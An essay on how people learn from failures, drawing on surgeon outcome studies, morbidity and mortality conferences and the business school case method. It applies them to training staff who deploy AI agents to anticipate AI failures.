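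Students who had heard about failures used 9.35 principles on average, compared with 7.47 for those who had heard about successes. The difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for an hour of training. The failure group had also written down more lessons after each story (3.9 against 2.3), and the statistical analysis suggested that this extra thought explained their advantage. Both groups had about the same number of good ideas that weren't in the stories, so the failure group wasn't just trying harder at everything. The benefit was greatest for students who already believed that people can learn from mistakes.

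Neither experiment measured discernment. A student scored a point for each principle she applied and lost nothing for advising precautions the agency didn't need. The coffee story is also much clearer than a real AI failure, because the entrepreneur correctly explains what she did wrong. After a real failure, people may dispute the cause for months, and they could remember a vivid story just as well if it gave the wrong cause.

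The evidence from real work comes from heart surgery. In *Learning from My Successes and from Others' Failures*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts for ten years, starting soon after a new technique for operating on a beating heart was introduced. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in the hospital, which happened in about 3% of cases. They then estimated how the odds of death in each of 6,516 operations varied with the outcomes of earlier operations, adjusting for the patient's health and for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

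| Each earlier operation of this kind | Change in the odds that the next patient dies |
|---|---|
| The surgeon's own, patient survived | 0.7% lower |
| The surgeon's own, patient died | 19% higher |
| A colleague's, patient survived | no clear change |
| A colleague's, patient died | 3.5% lower |

Surgeons seemed to learn from their own successes and their colleagues' failures, but did worse after their own failures. KC and colleagues' explanation is that a surgeon tends to blame her own bad result on bad luck or a difficult patient, which gives her nothing to avoid, but blames a colleague's on something the colleague did, which she can avoid.

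The benefit of colleagues' failures is the result that matters most for the proposal, but it is also one of the weakest. It reached only the 10% level of statistical significance, as did its difference from the effect of colleagues' successes (p = 0.08). When KC and colleagues allowed the effect of colleagues' failures to vary with a surgeon's own failures, the benefit grew with the number of patients she had lost, and it was undetectable for a surgeon who had lost none. The researchers also couldn't observe what surgeons knew about one another's cases. A hospital that had several deaths might have tightened its procedures, which would protect later patients even if no surgeon had learned anything.

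They also checked deaths at other hospitals, which had no significant effect. This reassured them that a trend across the whole field wasn't producing their results, but it is less encouraging for anyone who plans to train deployers from an incident database, where nearly every case happened somewhere else. The surgeons may not have heard about deaths elsewhere, a problem that a course would solve. But they may also have learned from colleagues because they knew the operating rooms, could ask questions and could see that the same thing might happen to them. A facilitator would have to supply all of that for a case from an unfamiliar company.

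Francesca Gino, one of the surgery study's three authors, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after the university found research misconduct in other papers of hers. She denies the misconduct. Many Co-Authors, a project by her collaborators, collects information on the source of the data in all her joint papers.

In a later study, *Giving up learning from failures*, Lee and Park (2024) found that heart surgeons did learn from their own failures up to a point, after which further failures stopped helping. The study covered 307 surgeons in California between 2003 and 2018. Lee and Park suggest that surgeons who keep failing lose the motivation to learn and the belief that they can.

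### Why other people's failures are easier to study

Laboratory experiments suggest why people learn so little from their own failures. In *Not Learning From Failure*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) ran five studies with 1,674 participants. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, then found out whether they were right. With only two options, being told "wrong" reveals the correct answer just as well as being told "right". Yet on a later test, people had learned less from the questions they got wrong, even when the researchers paid them to learn. They also remembered less about which answers they had chosen. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that people stop paying attention because failure hurts their self-esteem.

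To test this explanation, they had participants watch somebody else succeed or fail. Participants then learned as much from the other person's failure as from the other person's success. The finding therefore doesn't count against studying other organizations' AI failures, but it doesn't favor failures over successes either, whereas Bledow and colleagues found a clear advantage for failures. The tasks may explain why the results differ. The failure stories had their advantage because people thought more about them, and a one-word result on a quiz question leaves little to think about.

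*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* questions the quiz results, arguing that the scoring in the main task could produce the effect by itself. If participants ignore the feedback and repeat their first answer, those who were right the first time will score 100% and those who were wrong will score zero, though none of them has learned anything. In their reply, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach accept that a habit of answering consistently could explain the results in some versions of the task, but not in the original one.

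Other researchers have replicated the effect. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,306 people, and the first three reproduced it. (Researchers preregister an experiment by publishing their plan before they collect data.) Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, also reproduced it in two preregistered experiments with 520 people. They found that the effect shrank when the task presented failure as a loss and when the feedback spelled out the correct answer. They suspect that in many real jobs people have to keep paying attention after a failure.

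Her own organization's failures are the most relevant material for a deployer planning a course, and she has the logs. But whoever approved the agent may be in the room, and that person has the most reason to stop listening or to explain the failure away. Starting with another company's failure avoids this. Tallentire and colleagues noticed a similar effect in Scotland, where doctors criticized an expert on video more freely than they would have criticized a peer who had just performed in front of them.

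But studying other people's failures doesn't remove the problem completely. In a structured review, participants write down what could go wrong before they hear the outcome. Many will miss what did go wrong, and that is a failure of their own. ShadowBox trainees are in the same position each time they see that the experts disagreed with them. Dropping the prediction would be a mistake, since it provides the feedback. It makes more sense to let participants write their predictions privately and to explain fully, after each outcome, which cue pointed to it, instead of just telling them they were wrong.

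## What morbidity and mortality conferences teach

People learn little from their own failures. At morbidity and mortality (M&M) conferences, doctors discuss theirs in front of colleagues who may have treated the same patient. Hospitals have held these conferences for about a century, the longest test of structured review in any profession. Researchers know a fair amount about what hospitals change afterward but very little about whether participants' judgment improves.

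### From Codman's cards to a training requirement

Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in the early 1900s, wanted hospitals to follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked. He also wanted them to find out why treatments failed and to publish all their results so that people could compare surgeons. Few of his colleagues welcomed the idea. Codman opened his own small hospital and reported 123 errors among 337 patients.

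The surgeon Ernest Codman kept a card for every patient, including those who recovered, so he knew how often things went wrong. Later conferences also discussed failures, but many did not track how often they happened. According to *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023), surgeons and anesthesiologists were among the first to meet regularly to discuss complicated cases. In 1983, the body that accredits American residency programs, in which new doctors train on the job, began requiring each program to have a case review process (Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues, 2023, *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*).

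The accreditors don't say what a conference should look like, and practice varies a lot. Some departments meet occasionally to discuss an interesting case, while others review their complications every week and compare their complication rates with other hospitals'. Findings about "the M&M conference" therefore usually describe only one department's version of it.

### One session from start to finish

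*Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference* (Dermody, Thorne and Morrison, 2025) describes a monthly meeting at which an ear, nose and throat surgery department at the University of Michigan reviews three cases in an hour.

Surgeons and trainees submit every complication, every death within 90 days of surgery, every unplanned readmission or return to the operating room within 30 days, and near misses. The department's quality leaders then pick cases where care departed from the accepted standard (or the standard was unclear) or that involve a known complication colleagues should be able to recognize and manage.

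The trainee closest to the case presents it in ten minutes, using an eight-slide template. She starts with one sentence on what happened and says why the leaders chose the case. If care fell short of the standard, she also classifies the event on a scale based on whether the lapse reached the patient and how much harm it did. One slide covers the patient's history. The next two cover possible contributing factors, such as biases in the doctors' thinking, and then the apparent cause of the lapse. After a slide on the published research, she proposes actions, and a moderator leads five minutes of discussion. If a case calls for a change to the system, the department enters it in a database so that somebody can check later whether the change happened.

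In one of these cases, a doctor ordered treatment to prevent blood clots soon after a patient's surgery. The records system dropped the order when the patient moved to a ward, so the patient wasn't getting the treatment. Residents had known about this fault for years and had worked around it. Within two weeks of the conference, the hospital changed the system so that these orders carry over for all patients.

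The residents could predict that failure without any training, but nobody who could fix the software had heard about it, or at least nobody had acted. Something similar is probably true in many companies that use AI. The people who work with an agent every day may know which requests it gets wrong, and a deployer could ask them before paying for a course.

### Which errors surgeons forgive

The sociologist Charles Bosk observed surgeons in training at an American teaching hospital for his book *Forgive and Remember* (1979). He found that senior surgeons cared less about how much damage an error did than about what it revealed of the person who made it. They distinguished

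- technical errors, where a trainee's hands or skills let her down,
- errors of judgment, where she chose the wrong treatment,
- normative errors, where she failed in a duty, for example by hiding a problem from her superior,
- quasi-normative errors, where she ignored one senior surgeon's personal way of doing things.

Senior surgeons forgave technical errors and errors of judgment if the trainee admitted them quickly and didn't keep repeating them. They judged normative errors much more harshly, even when they did no harm, because a surgeon who hides things can't be trusted with patients.

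At the conference, the senior surgeon took public responsibility for the failure. Bosk called this "putting on the hair shirt", after the garment penitents wore. Trainees could see that a respected surgeon can admit mistakes without losing their standing. They could also see that the conference left out most normative errors, which seniors dealt with in private.

All of this supports foresight without teaching it directly, because a department cannot learn from errors its members hide. AI deployers have not yet agreed on which errors to excuse. For example, they have not settled whether it is forgivable to give an agent permission to delete files because the vendor's setup guide suggested it. A group that reviews cases together will reach its own answers to such questions, whether or not the facilitator plans it. One good norm would be "Report it the same day and you won't be in trouble."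 Accepting "All models make things up" as an excuse would be a mistake, because it excuses whoever chose to use a model where made-up answers do harm.

### How openly doctors discuss errors

A hospital can hold morbidity and mortality conferences every month and rarely discuss errors in them. In *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences*, Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues (2003) had trained physicians observe 332 case presentations at four American teaching hospitals in 2000 and 2001.

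| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations observed | 100 | 232 |
| Average length | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Share of time for audience discussion | 15% | 37% |
| Presentations that included harm from care | 37% | 72% |
| Presentations that included an error causing such harm | 18% | 42% |
| Harmful errors that the group discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
| Harmful errors that the group traced to a particular cause | 38% | 79% |

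Most of the internal medicine sessions weren't about failures. Invited speakers took up 43% of the time, and when a case did contain a harmful error, the group treated it as an error only about half the time. The surgeons did better on every measure and spent about a third as much time on each case. But session leaders in both specialties seldom said explicitly that they were discussing an error or mentioned having made one themselves.

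The figures are 25 years old, and training programs may have improved since. But the figures are still a fair warning to a company planning a monthly session on AI failures. Hearing an interesting talk by an outsider is more pleasant than examining a colleague's mistake, so such talks could easily replace the case reviews unless someone prevents it.

### Popularity with participants

Researchers have mostly measured whether participants liked the conference, rather than whether the hospital changed something afterward or clinicians' judgment improved. *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation* (Steel, Janda and colleagues, 2024) found 16 eligible studies of how hospitals organize the meetings, 13 of which relied on surveys of organizers or participants. The review excluded studies that measured patients' outcomes, so it can't tell us whether patients benefited.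 De Vos and colleagues report that their group's review of ways to measure effectiveness found a similar reliance on surveys and little agreement between studies on what to measure.

Participants tend to approve of improvements to the format. In Michigan, attendees rated presentations on a five-point scale for three months before the department introduced its template and three months after. They rated overall quality 4.5 before the template, and every rating rose afterward. The rating for benefit to patients' outcomes rose from 2.88 to 3.78. The rating for identifying corrective actions rose least, from 3.61 to 3.80, which is disappointing because that is the part that leads to changes. The department received 127 survey responses before the template and 61 after it. If the less enthusiastic attendees stopped responding, the scores would have risen even if the template had no effect.

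In *Electronic Voting to Improve Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, Zindel, Kaderli and colleagues (2018) describe how they tried to reduce the influence of senior doctors at a surgical department in Bern, Switzerland. After each discussion, everyone in the room voted anonymously by remote control on what had caused the complication. Average satisfaction rose from 2.6 to 3.7 out of 5, and the rating for educational effectiveness from 2.63 to 3.36. Participants also felt somewhat more comfortable in the meetings. Their view of how the department dealt with errors in general barely changed, from 3.0 to 3.1. The department changed how it selected and presented cases at the same time, so the improvements may not be due to the voting alone.

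### Changes that hospitals made

The evidence that the conferences lead to action is better. In *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, François, Prate and colleagues (2016) followed 59 conferences at three French university hospitals. They read a year of each conference's paperwork, observed a meeting, and then spent another year checking what happened to the decisions.

The conferences produced 282 plans for improvement, such as a new checklist or better access to a service. Departments carried out 187 of them fully and 28 partly, or 76% in all. That is a respectable rate given that only about half of the plans named a person in charge and a third had a deadline. But the hospitals checked the effect of only 73 plans, 35 of them with a formal audit or indicator, so it is unknown whether the others helped. Seventeen of the 59 conferences had no identifiable plans, only eight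 routinely followed up on earlier decisions, and three used a structured method to analyze causes.

François and colleagues also found that, after adjustment for other factors, two features were associated with more productive conferences: a standard format for presenting cases and a written record of decisions. The second finding is partly circular, because the researchers used those records to find and count the decisions. Their measure of effectiveness also adds points for every plan, so a department with ten trivial plans could outscore one with a single plan that saved lives.

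At least 19 studies with control groups have tested changes to the conference format. In these studies, the conference led to more improvement projects when hospitals updated its objectives, standardized parts of it or attached it to a formal quality committee. This agrees with the French results and makes sense, since a committee can assign work that busy surgeons might otherwise forget.

It is much less clear whether patients did better as a result. François and colleagues note that a few hospitals have reported fewer cardiac arrests or fewer cases of pneumonia among patients on ventilators, while others found no improvement, perhaps because the harms are too rare for one hospital to detect a change. Samost-Williams and colleagues reviewed seven studies of conferences that bring together several professions or specialties, such as surgeons, anesthesiologists and nurses. In one study, a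 hospital rose from one star to three in a national rating of heart surgery after it introduced monthly conferences, but the conferences were part of a larger improvement project. None of the seven studies had a control group.

Conferences that are good at producing changes may be worse at teaching. Steel and colleagues found that hospitals pursued education and improvement equally often, but several studies described the two aims as conflicting. For instance, a conference meant to teach might choose a rare and puzzling complication over a dull fault in the ordering software that the hospital could fix. Deployers will face the same choice when they pick AI cases, and it would help to say at the start of a session which aim it serves.

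### Evidence on judgment

The best evidence on whether reviewing cases improves judgment would come from studies that test what clinicians know or can do. Effects on education were inconsistent across the 19 controlled studies, probably because the researchers used methods poorly suited to educational questions. The results are therefore weak evidence that the conferences fail to teach, but nobody can cite a century of M&M conferences as proof that case review trains judgment.

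One result looks like better judgment at first sight. In a study that Samost-Williams and colleagues reviewed, a surgical department adopted a structured format for its discussions. Before the change, most participants judged a complication avoidable in 23% of cases, and afterward in 54%. Samost-Williams and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had become better at recognizing avoidable complications. They may have. But nobody had an independent count of how many complications really were avoidable, so the surgeons may simply have become readier to call things avoidable, much as a deployer can double her hit rate by warning about everything. (Hindsight bias pushes people toward that verdict too.)

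After the Bern department introduced anonymous voting, surgeons attributed complications to the patient's underlying disease in 28% of votes, down from 43%. The shares of votes for poor technique and poor management didn't change significantly, but "misadventure", meaning a random event that nobody could have controlled, rose from 1% to 16%, and "unclear" rose from 1% to 8%. Perhaps the surgeons were more honest about their uncertainty once their seniors couldn't see their answers. But the department had also changed which complications it discussed, so the causes themselves may have been different. Either way, a group's conclusions about causes depend partly on how the organizers run the meeting, so they are an unreliable measure of what its members have learned.

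The closest thing to evidence on performance remains a study of Massachusetts heart surgeons by KC and coauthors, which found that a surgeon's patients died slightly less often after a colleague's failures. The researchers didn't observe any conferences, so they can't say whether the surgeons learned anything at them.

A direct test would ask clinicians to predict complications before they happen. De Vos and colleagues describe a format close to this at their own hospital in Leiden, the Netherlands. At a weekly meeting, surgeons, trainees and ward nurses review every patient who went home in the past week, whether or not anything went wrong. They also discuss what problems to expect for every patient due to be admitted in the coming week. The team therefore discusses each planned admission twice, once in advance and once when the result is known.

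This format fixes two weaknesses of the ordinary conference as training in anticipating problems. Participants see how often things go well, which Codman's cards would also have shown them, and they get feedback on their expectations within weeks. De Vos and colleagues report that the format seems to widen the team's focus, but they report no test of its effect on judgment. Such a test would take little effort, because each participant would only have to write down a probability of trouble for every patient on next week's list. A company with a few dozen AI uses could copy the format, reviewing last month's uses and next month's plans in the same hour.

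Radiologists have made a similar change by adopting peer learning, in which colleagues share instructive cases instead of grading one another's work. *Peer learning in emergency radiology* describes a program in which 17% of the cases were "great calls", where a colleague had spotted something difficult. Participants preferred the program to the older grading system, and it found more errors.

### Blame, hierarchy and legal protection

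Hospitals have spent decades trying to make it safe to talk about failure at these conferences, with mixed success. In *Implementation status of morbidity and mortality conferences in Austrian hospitals*, 203 chief physicians said they held the conferences, and 100 of them thought theirs could be better. They complained most about lack of time, but also about hierarchy and a culture of "shame and blame".

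The usual remedy for blame is to look for faults in the system instead of in the person, but this is hard to do. De Vos and colleagues cite a pediatric surgery department that restructured its conference partly for this purpose and still attributed 79% of failures to individuals, down from nearly all. They advise against ending a discussion with "be more careful next time", because the group should work out what would make it easier to be careful. They also note that doctors involved in a bad case often blame themselves, even when their colleagues are kind. Members of a close team may also hold back criticism to avoid offending one another.

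Deployers can apply lessons about the system more directly than surgeons can. A surgeon who hears that "the system" failed may feel that the lesson is for the administrators, while a deployer decides what an agent can access and who approves its actions. But deployers also have a temptation to blame the model, much as surgeons in Bern often blamed the patient's disease. "The AI hallucinated" could easily become the equivalent explanation in a company, and even when it is true, it doesn't explain why someone connected the AI to the payroll.

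Hierarchy is a problem because junior people often know what happened and senior people decide what the group will say about it. The Bern department had its lowest-ranking intern present each case. De Vos and colleagues warn that junior presenters can be vulnerable because they depend on the people questioning them. They suggest having a skilled moderator invite comments from those who find it hard to speak up. One study in Steel and colleagues' review tested meetings that concealed identities. Participants liked the idea, but the study found no effect on how educational they found the meetings or on whether discussion focused on systems or individuals.

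In a company, the hardest person to question is likely to be the executive who championed the AI system. A moderator who reports to that executive will struggle to ask why the pilot skipped testing. Having participants vote or write down predictions helps only if they do it before the executive speaks. Zindel and colleagues concede that their participants voted after the discussion, when senior surgeons had already spoken.

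Hospitals in the United States also have legal protection that most companies lack. A 2005 federal law lets them report safety information to specially listed organizations, and it generally keeps the analyses prepared for that purpose confidential and out of lawsuits. The law doesn't protect the underlying facts, and courts can still obtain the patient's medical record. State laws also protect doctors' reviews of one another, though the strength of that protection varies.

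Having lawyers run a company's review doesn't reliably keep it private. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, outside investigators wrote a report at the direction of the bank's lawyers. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing it, because the bank would probably have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway.

The legal risk depends on the case. A session on another company's published failure reveals nothing about the company holding it until participants name their own planned uses with the same weakness. If they write "our invoice agent has this problem too" and the company goes ahead without changing it, the note could later help a plaintiff show that the company knew. Some lawyers will conclude that staff shouldn't write anything down, but that would remove the predictions that make the session useful. It would be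 better to record what the company decided about each warning and why. A company that reviews its own incidents should get legal advice before the first session.

A company can copy the moderators and private votes of M&M conferences more easily than the obligation to attend. Residents go because their training programs require it, and because surgeons have come to see facing their complications as part of being a surgeon. A deployer who skips the AI session to meet a deadline breaks no similar rule or professional norm.

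### AI errors before the conference

Hospitals use a lot of AI, so they are the obvious place to try morbidity and mortality conferences on AI failures. Several groups have proposed this, but no hospital appears to have published results.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan in which clinicians report what they asked the AI system, what it answered, what a safe answer would have been and what happened next. Investigators add technical details such as the model version and the logs, if they can get them. A panel then describes each event in four parts: the trigger that exposed a weakness, the mechanism that produced the risk, the effect on care and the corrective action.

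One of their examples concerns methotrexate, a drug that people with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week and that can kill if taken daily. A new patient's records include the dose but not the schedule, and her pill bottle is wrongly labeled "daily". The AI system recommends a daily refill. The trigger is the incomplete record and the wrong label, and the mechanism is that the model relied on the label. The effect on care is a dangerous recommendation that a doctor might accept. The corrective actions include an automatic check of dosing frequency and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills.

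To avoid a choice between blaming the AI and blaming the clinician, Mui and colleagues have the panel look for sources of risk at every stage, from the patient's data to the hospital's controls. They also adapt the format to account for differences between AI systems and surgeons. A vendor may update a model before anyone can reproduce the error, for example, and may hold the only logs. If the panel can't get the information it needs, it records the gap as a weakness in the hospital's oversight.

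The plan is sensible but almost untested. The researchers generated all five example cases with AI models, and none involves a real patient. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match two of the paper's authors, and the examples are clear-cut. Outside reviewers would probably agree less often on a messy case with half the logs missing. The errors also look more like lack of ability than misbehavior, since a model with better medical knowledge would have avoided them.

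The corrective actions in the five cases are checks, warnings, guidance and reviews by specialists, and none includes training. This fits the pattern at ordinary M&M conferences, where there is stronger evidence of changes in hospital procedures than of changes in how people think. Some of the remedies also rely on people to catch the AI's mistakes. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani of the health system MedStar describes simulations in which doctors used AI drafts to answer patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the doctors missed it. If a conference responds to every AI failure by having a doctor check the output, it may not prevent many further failures.

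Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has gone further in practice, though it uses its ordinary safety reviews instead of a separate conference. According to Joyce, Economou and Silcox's *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026), staff can flag AI involvement when they report a safety event. A clinician who knows AI then joins the usual review, along with the people accountable for the tool, and records the cause, the severity and the steps to prevent a repeat. Staff can raise other concerns, such as a tool that fits poorly into their workflow, through a separate channel. Joyce and colleagues don't report whether this has reduced errors. They ask policymakers to consider further legal protection for hospitals that share what they learn about AI risks, which suggests that not everyone finds the existing protections sufficient.

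MedStar has a similar reporting option, which Ratwani calls "a weak solution" because staff may not realize that AI was involved in the problem. A conference can't review the cases they miss. Duke tracks normalized counts of AI problems by tool, severity and location, so its reviewers can check whether a failure is rare or typical of the tool. Codman wanted this kind of tracking, and most conferences lack it.

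## What the business school case method teaches

An M&M conference begins with the complication, so the doctors know how the case ended before they discuss it. A business school class stops the story at the point where a manager has to decide, which is closer to the position of a deployer deciding whether to turn an agent on. Students who learn from cases do somewhat better on exams than students who learn from lectures, but there is much less evidence that they judge new situations better. The most useful experiments suggest having learners compare two cases instead of studying them one at a time, as they usually do.

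### From law school to business school

Harvard Law School taught with cases before the business school did. In 1870 its new dean, Christopher Columbus Langdell, replaced textbooks with the decisions of appeal courts and made students work out the legal principles for themselves. Many students were outraged, and enrollment fell from 165 to 117 in three years, according to *Making the Case* (Harvard Magazine, 2003), by the Harvard business professor David Garvin. But by 1920 cases had become the dominant way to teach law.

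Langdell believed that a decision that didn't fit the doctrine was wrong and not worth studying. Law professors now look for those decisions, because students learn more where the lines are hard to draw. They also ask "hypotheticals", questions that change one fact of a case, such as whether the same zoning law would apply if the house stood by the ocean instead of the highway. These questions show students where a principle stops applying. Deployers also need to know where a lesson stops applying, or each new lesson will only make them warn more often.

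Harvard Business School opened in 1908 and meant to copy the law school's case method, but nobody had published thousands of business decisions for it to use. Quartz's *The problem with Harvard Business School case studies* recounts how the school struggled to find problems for its classes under its first dean. His successor, Wallace Donham, was a law graduate who knew the method well. He paid a research bureau to write cases from 1920 to 1925, and Poets&Quants' *Harvard Business School's Case Method Is Officially 100 Years Old* (2021) dates the school's first case to 1921. AI deployers have a similar shortage of cases today. Incident databases contain plenty of reports, but somebody has to pay to turn them into cases.

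Donham also left the businessman's decision out of his cases, whereas a legal case includes the judge's decision. His cases mixed relevant and irrelevant facts so that students could practice picking out the ones that mattered, and they usually allowed more than one reasonable answer.

### How a class runs

A typical Harvard case has 10 to 20 pages of text and several pages of figures about a real company. Students spend at least two hours on it, often with a small study group, and come to class with a decision and a plan for carrying it out. The instructor calls on someone to open, sometimes without warning. That student talks for five to ten minutes, and then the instructor asks the other 80 to 100 students the same question. She steers the debate by pointing out where students disagree and may close with a few lessons.

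After the discussion, many instructors reveal what the company did and how it turned out, often in a short follow-up called a "B case". A class can work well as a debate without this step, but courses for AI deployers should require it, because students who never learn the outcome get feedback mainly on whether they persuaded the class. At Harvard, class participation can count for half the grade.

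An M&M conference has advantages over the case method, because participants can question the patient's doctors and the hospital can fix the fault afterward. Business students can't change anything at the company. But they have to commit to a position before they know the answer, which limits hindsight bias. Participants in M&M conferences rarely have to do this.

Harvard Medical School adopted a version of the method in 1985 that falls between the two. A group of six to eight students gets a patient's story in five or six installments. After each one they list what they would need to know to explain it, spend two days finding out, and come back for the next.

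### The claim that cases build judgment

Defenders of the case method claim that students who have worked through enough decisions get better at sizing up a new one, because they can see what it has in common with others and what is peculiar to it. They don't claim that students will meet the same situations again. Harvard Magazine also lists practice in persuading people and "courage to act under uncertainty" as benefits.

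Harvard's business students prepare two or three cases a day, so a deployer who discusses one case a month would take a year to discuss as many as they do in about a week. If judgment comes from sheer repetition, a monthly session can't build much of it. Short cases would help. Rita McGrath, who teaches strategy at Columbia Business School, writes that executives bring so much context of their own that long cases aren't very useful to them. She uses brief ones, along with stories from the executives' own company and newspaper clippings.

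### Objections and replies

Henry Mintzberg, a management professor at McGill University, is probably the method's best-known critic. In *Developing Managers*, he calls case studies "disconnected experience" and complains that they make management look like "posturing and pronouncing". In his satirical story *Jack's Turn*, a student has to tell the class what a company should do, though he knows it only from a few hours' reading. Another character, Bill, later runs an appliance company with that old case still in mind. He gets rid of a few thousand employees and launches a glitzy high-tech strategy, but Mintzberg doesn't reveal how it turns out.

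Mintzberg objects partly because the case writer has already done the hard work of interviewing people, collecting figures and discarding most of what she found, which a manager would have to do herself. This objection applies fairly strongly to AI failure cases. A deployer may read on the second page of a case that an agent could pay refunds without approval, but in her own company she may have to ask the vendor and two departments to find that out.

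Donham's irrelevant facts partly address this, as do the gaps that case writers leave on purpose. But picking the important facts out of a packet is easier than realizing that a fact is missing. Carl Kester, then the chair of Harvard's MBA program, told Harvard Magazine that he wanted students to ask what information they need and how to get it, as the medical students do. A facilitator could teach this by handing out only what the vendor's brochure says about a system, and providing the permissions, test results or logs only when a participant asks for them. At the end, she would share whatever nobody had asked for, so the group could see what it forgot.

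Another objection is that the method rewards confident talk. Harvard Magazine largely concedes that classes reward decisiveness over caution, that some students become "trigger-happy", and that few publicly change their minds. Positions tend to harden as the debate goes on. Defenders reply that managers have to act on partial information and win over their colleagues, and that waiting has drawbacks too. This is fair for people who will run companies, but deployers often lose little by waiting, so "I'd try it on dummy data first" should count as a complete answer.

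In a class on AI failures, the confident talkers may well be pessimists. If every case ends badly, the participant who always predicts disaster will always be right, and colleagues will start deferring to her. The facilitator can avoid this by scoring written predictions instead of comments and by including some cases in which nothing went wrong.

Success in class can also make people overconfident outside it. In Canadian HR Reporter's *World-renowned management academic Henry Mintzberg takes apart MBA education*, Mintzberg said that MBAs teach people to believe "they're prepared to manage anything". A deployer who did well on a dozen cases might similarly feel qualified to approve a system she has never examined.

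In a 2006 editorial, *Save Research—Abandon the Case Method of Teaching*, the marketing professor Steven Shugan argued that case teaching keeps research findings out of the classroom. A story about one company, usually one that survived, is a poor substitute for a study of several hundred. Similarly, deployers who spend an hour on one spectacular deletion don't learn in that hour how often agents delete things or which safeguards have worked in tests.

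One reply is that cases can present research, and many now teach techniques such as valuation and forecasting. Kester thought this had gone too far and complained that too many cases were becoming "glorified problem sets" with a single right answer. Both views allow a session to combine an open-ended decision with research, for example by handing out the research after participants have committed to a decision. Other defenses of the method are less useful to a company. Orpen (1982), in *Reconsidering the case study method in management*, argued partly that cases hold management together as an academic discipline, which is irrelevant to a firm that wants fewer AI failures.

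In an interview with the magazine NZ Management, Mintzberg dismissed learning from cases as "voyeurism" but allowed that people who already manage can learn from cases about others. Most deployers have an advantage over the students he has in mind, because they have worked for years in the business where they will use the AI system. They know what a normal invoice looks like, for example, even if they have never watched an agent process one.

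### Case teaching compared with lectures

*A meta-analysis of the influence of case method and lecture teaching* (Bayona and Durán León, 2024) pooled 22 studies. Case teaching improved knowledge and skills more than lectures did. It had no significant effect on motivation and attitudes, which casts a little doubt on some teachers' belief that the method gives students courage.

Most of the other evidence comes from health care, where "case-based learning" usually means small groups and more guidance than at a business school. The Australian Catholic University summarizes this evidence in *Case-based learning for professional practice*. In 11 randomized trials with 1,339 pharmacy students, those who learned from cases scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on exams than those who had lectures, so the average student in the case groups would have outscored about 72% of the lecture students.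 *Application of case-based learning in psychology teaching* reports an advantage of 0.68 standard deviations across 15 studies. The largest estimates are the least trustworthy. *Academic Performance and Perceptions of Undergraduate Medical Students in Case-Based Learning* (Maia, Andrade and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 studies with 7,667 students and found very large effects on exam results, but rated the certainty of that evidence as very low.

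These results weaken Shugan's objection somewhat, because students who spent their time on cases still learned the material. They don't refute it, since an exam covers only what the teacher chose to include.

Exam marks also don't directly measure judgment. A review of 22 controlled studies, which ACU also summarizes, found a large gain in critical thinking but no reliable gain in problem-solving, teamwork or communication. A deployer who analyzes one case well may still be unable to tell which of ten new plans will go wrong.

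Students' opinions are a poor guide to what the case method teaches. Harvard Medical School chose the first students for its new curriculum at random, so researchers could compare them fairly with classmates on the old one. The two groups had similar scores on board certification tests and didn't differ significantly in biomedical knowledge. But graduates of the new curriculum reported being more comfortable with people and more competent at handling patients' psychological and social problems. They may have been right, since the board tests may not have measured these skills. *Exploration of the efficacy of the case method of teaching* also lists better learning and more engagement among the benefits that students noted, and a poor grasp of course content among the drawbacks. A company that evaluates its AI sessions with a feedback form will learn little about what they teach, as hospitals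 did from surveys of their M&M conferences.

### One case at a time, or two together

The strongest evidence about how to use cases comes from negotiation training. It concerns transfer, which means applying a lesson to a new situation that looks different. People are surprisingly bad at this. In an experiment by the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting up his army and attacking along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumor with rays without burning the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Most participants didn't see this until someone hinted that the general's story might help.

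Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999), in *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, tested whether comparing two cases would make people more likely to use a lesson unprompted. Researchers have often taught the contingent contract in such experiments. Suppose a supplier is certain that its parts will arrive by Friday and the buyer doubts it. Instead of compromising on the price, both may do better if the buyer agrees to pay extra when the parts come on time and much less when they don't, because each side then expects to come out ahead.

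In the first of two experiments, undergraduates who had practiced drawing analogies were more likely to propose the best strategies and less likely to propose compromises. In the second, business school students all received the same two cases, but some had to draw an analogy between them while others received them separately. In a new negotiation afterward, the students who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely as the others to use the strategy from the cases.

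That experiment was small, with about 30 people in each group. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) put the effect at 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 1.31, so it could be modest or very large. A later experiment with about 500 participants found an effect of 0.55. In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 2003), some teams compared two cases and stated the principle the cases shared, while other teams analyzed the same cases separately. The teams that compared were again more likely to use the strategy in a new face-to-face negotiation. The teams that analyzed the cases separately did no better than people with no training.

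This is uncomfortable for business schools, which normally assign one case per class. It doesn't test their method directly, because a good instructor spends over an hour on each case and may refer back to earlier ones. But it means a company can't assume its staff will connect January's case with March's on their own. Teams also transferred the lesson about as well as individuals, so group discussion may not add much to this skill, and the lone accountant could do the exercise by herself.

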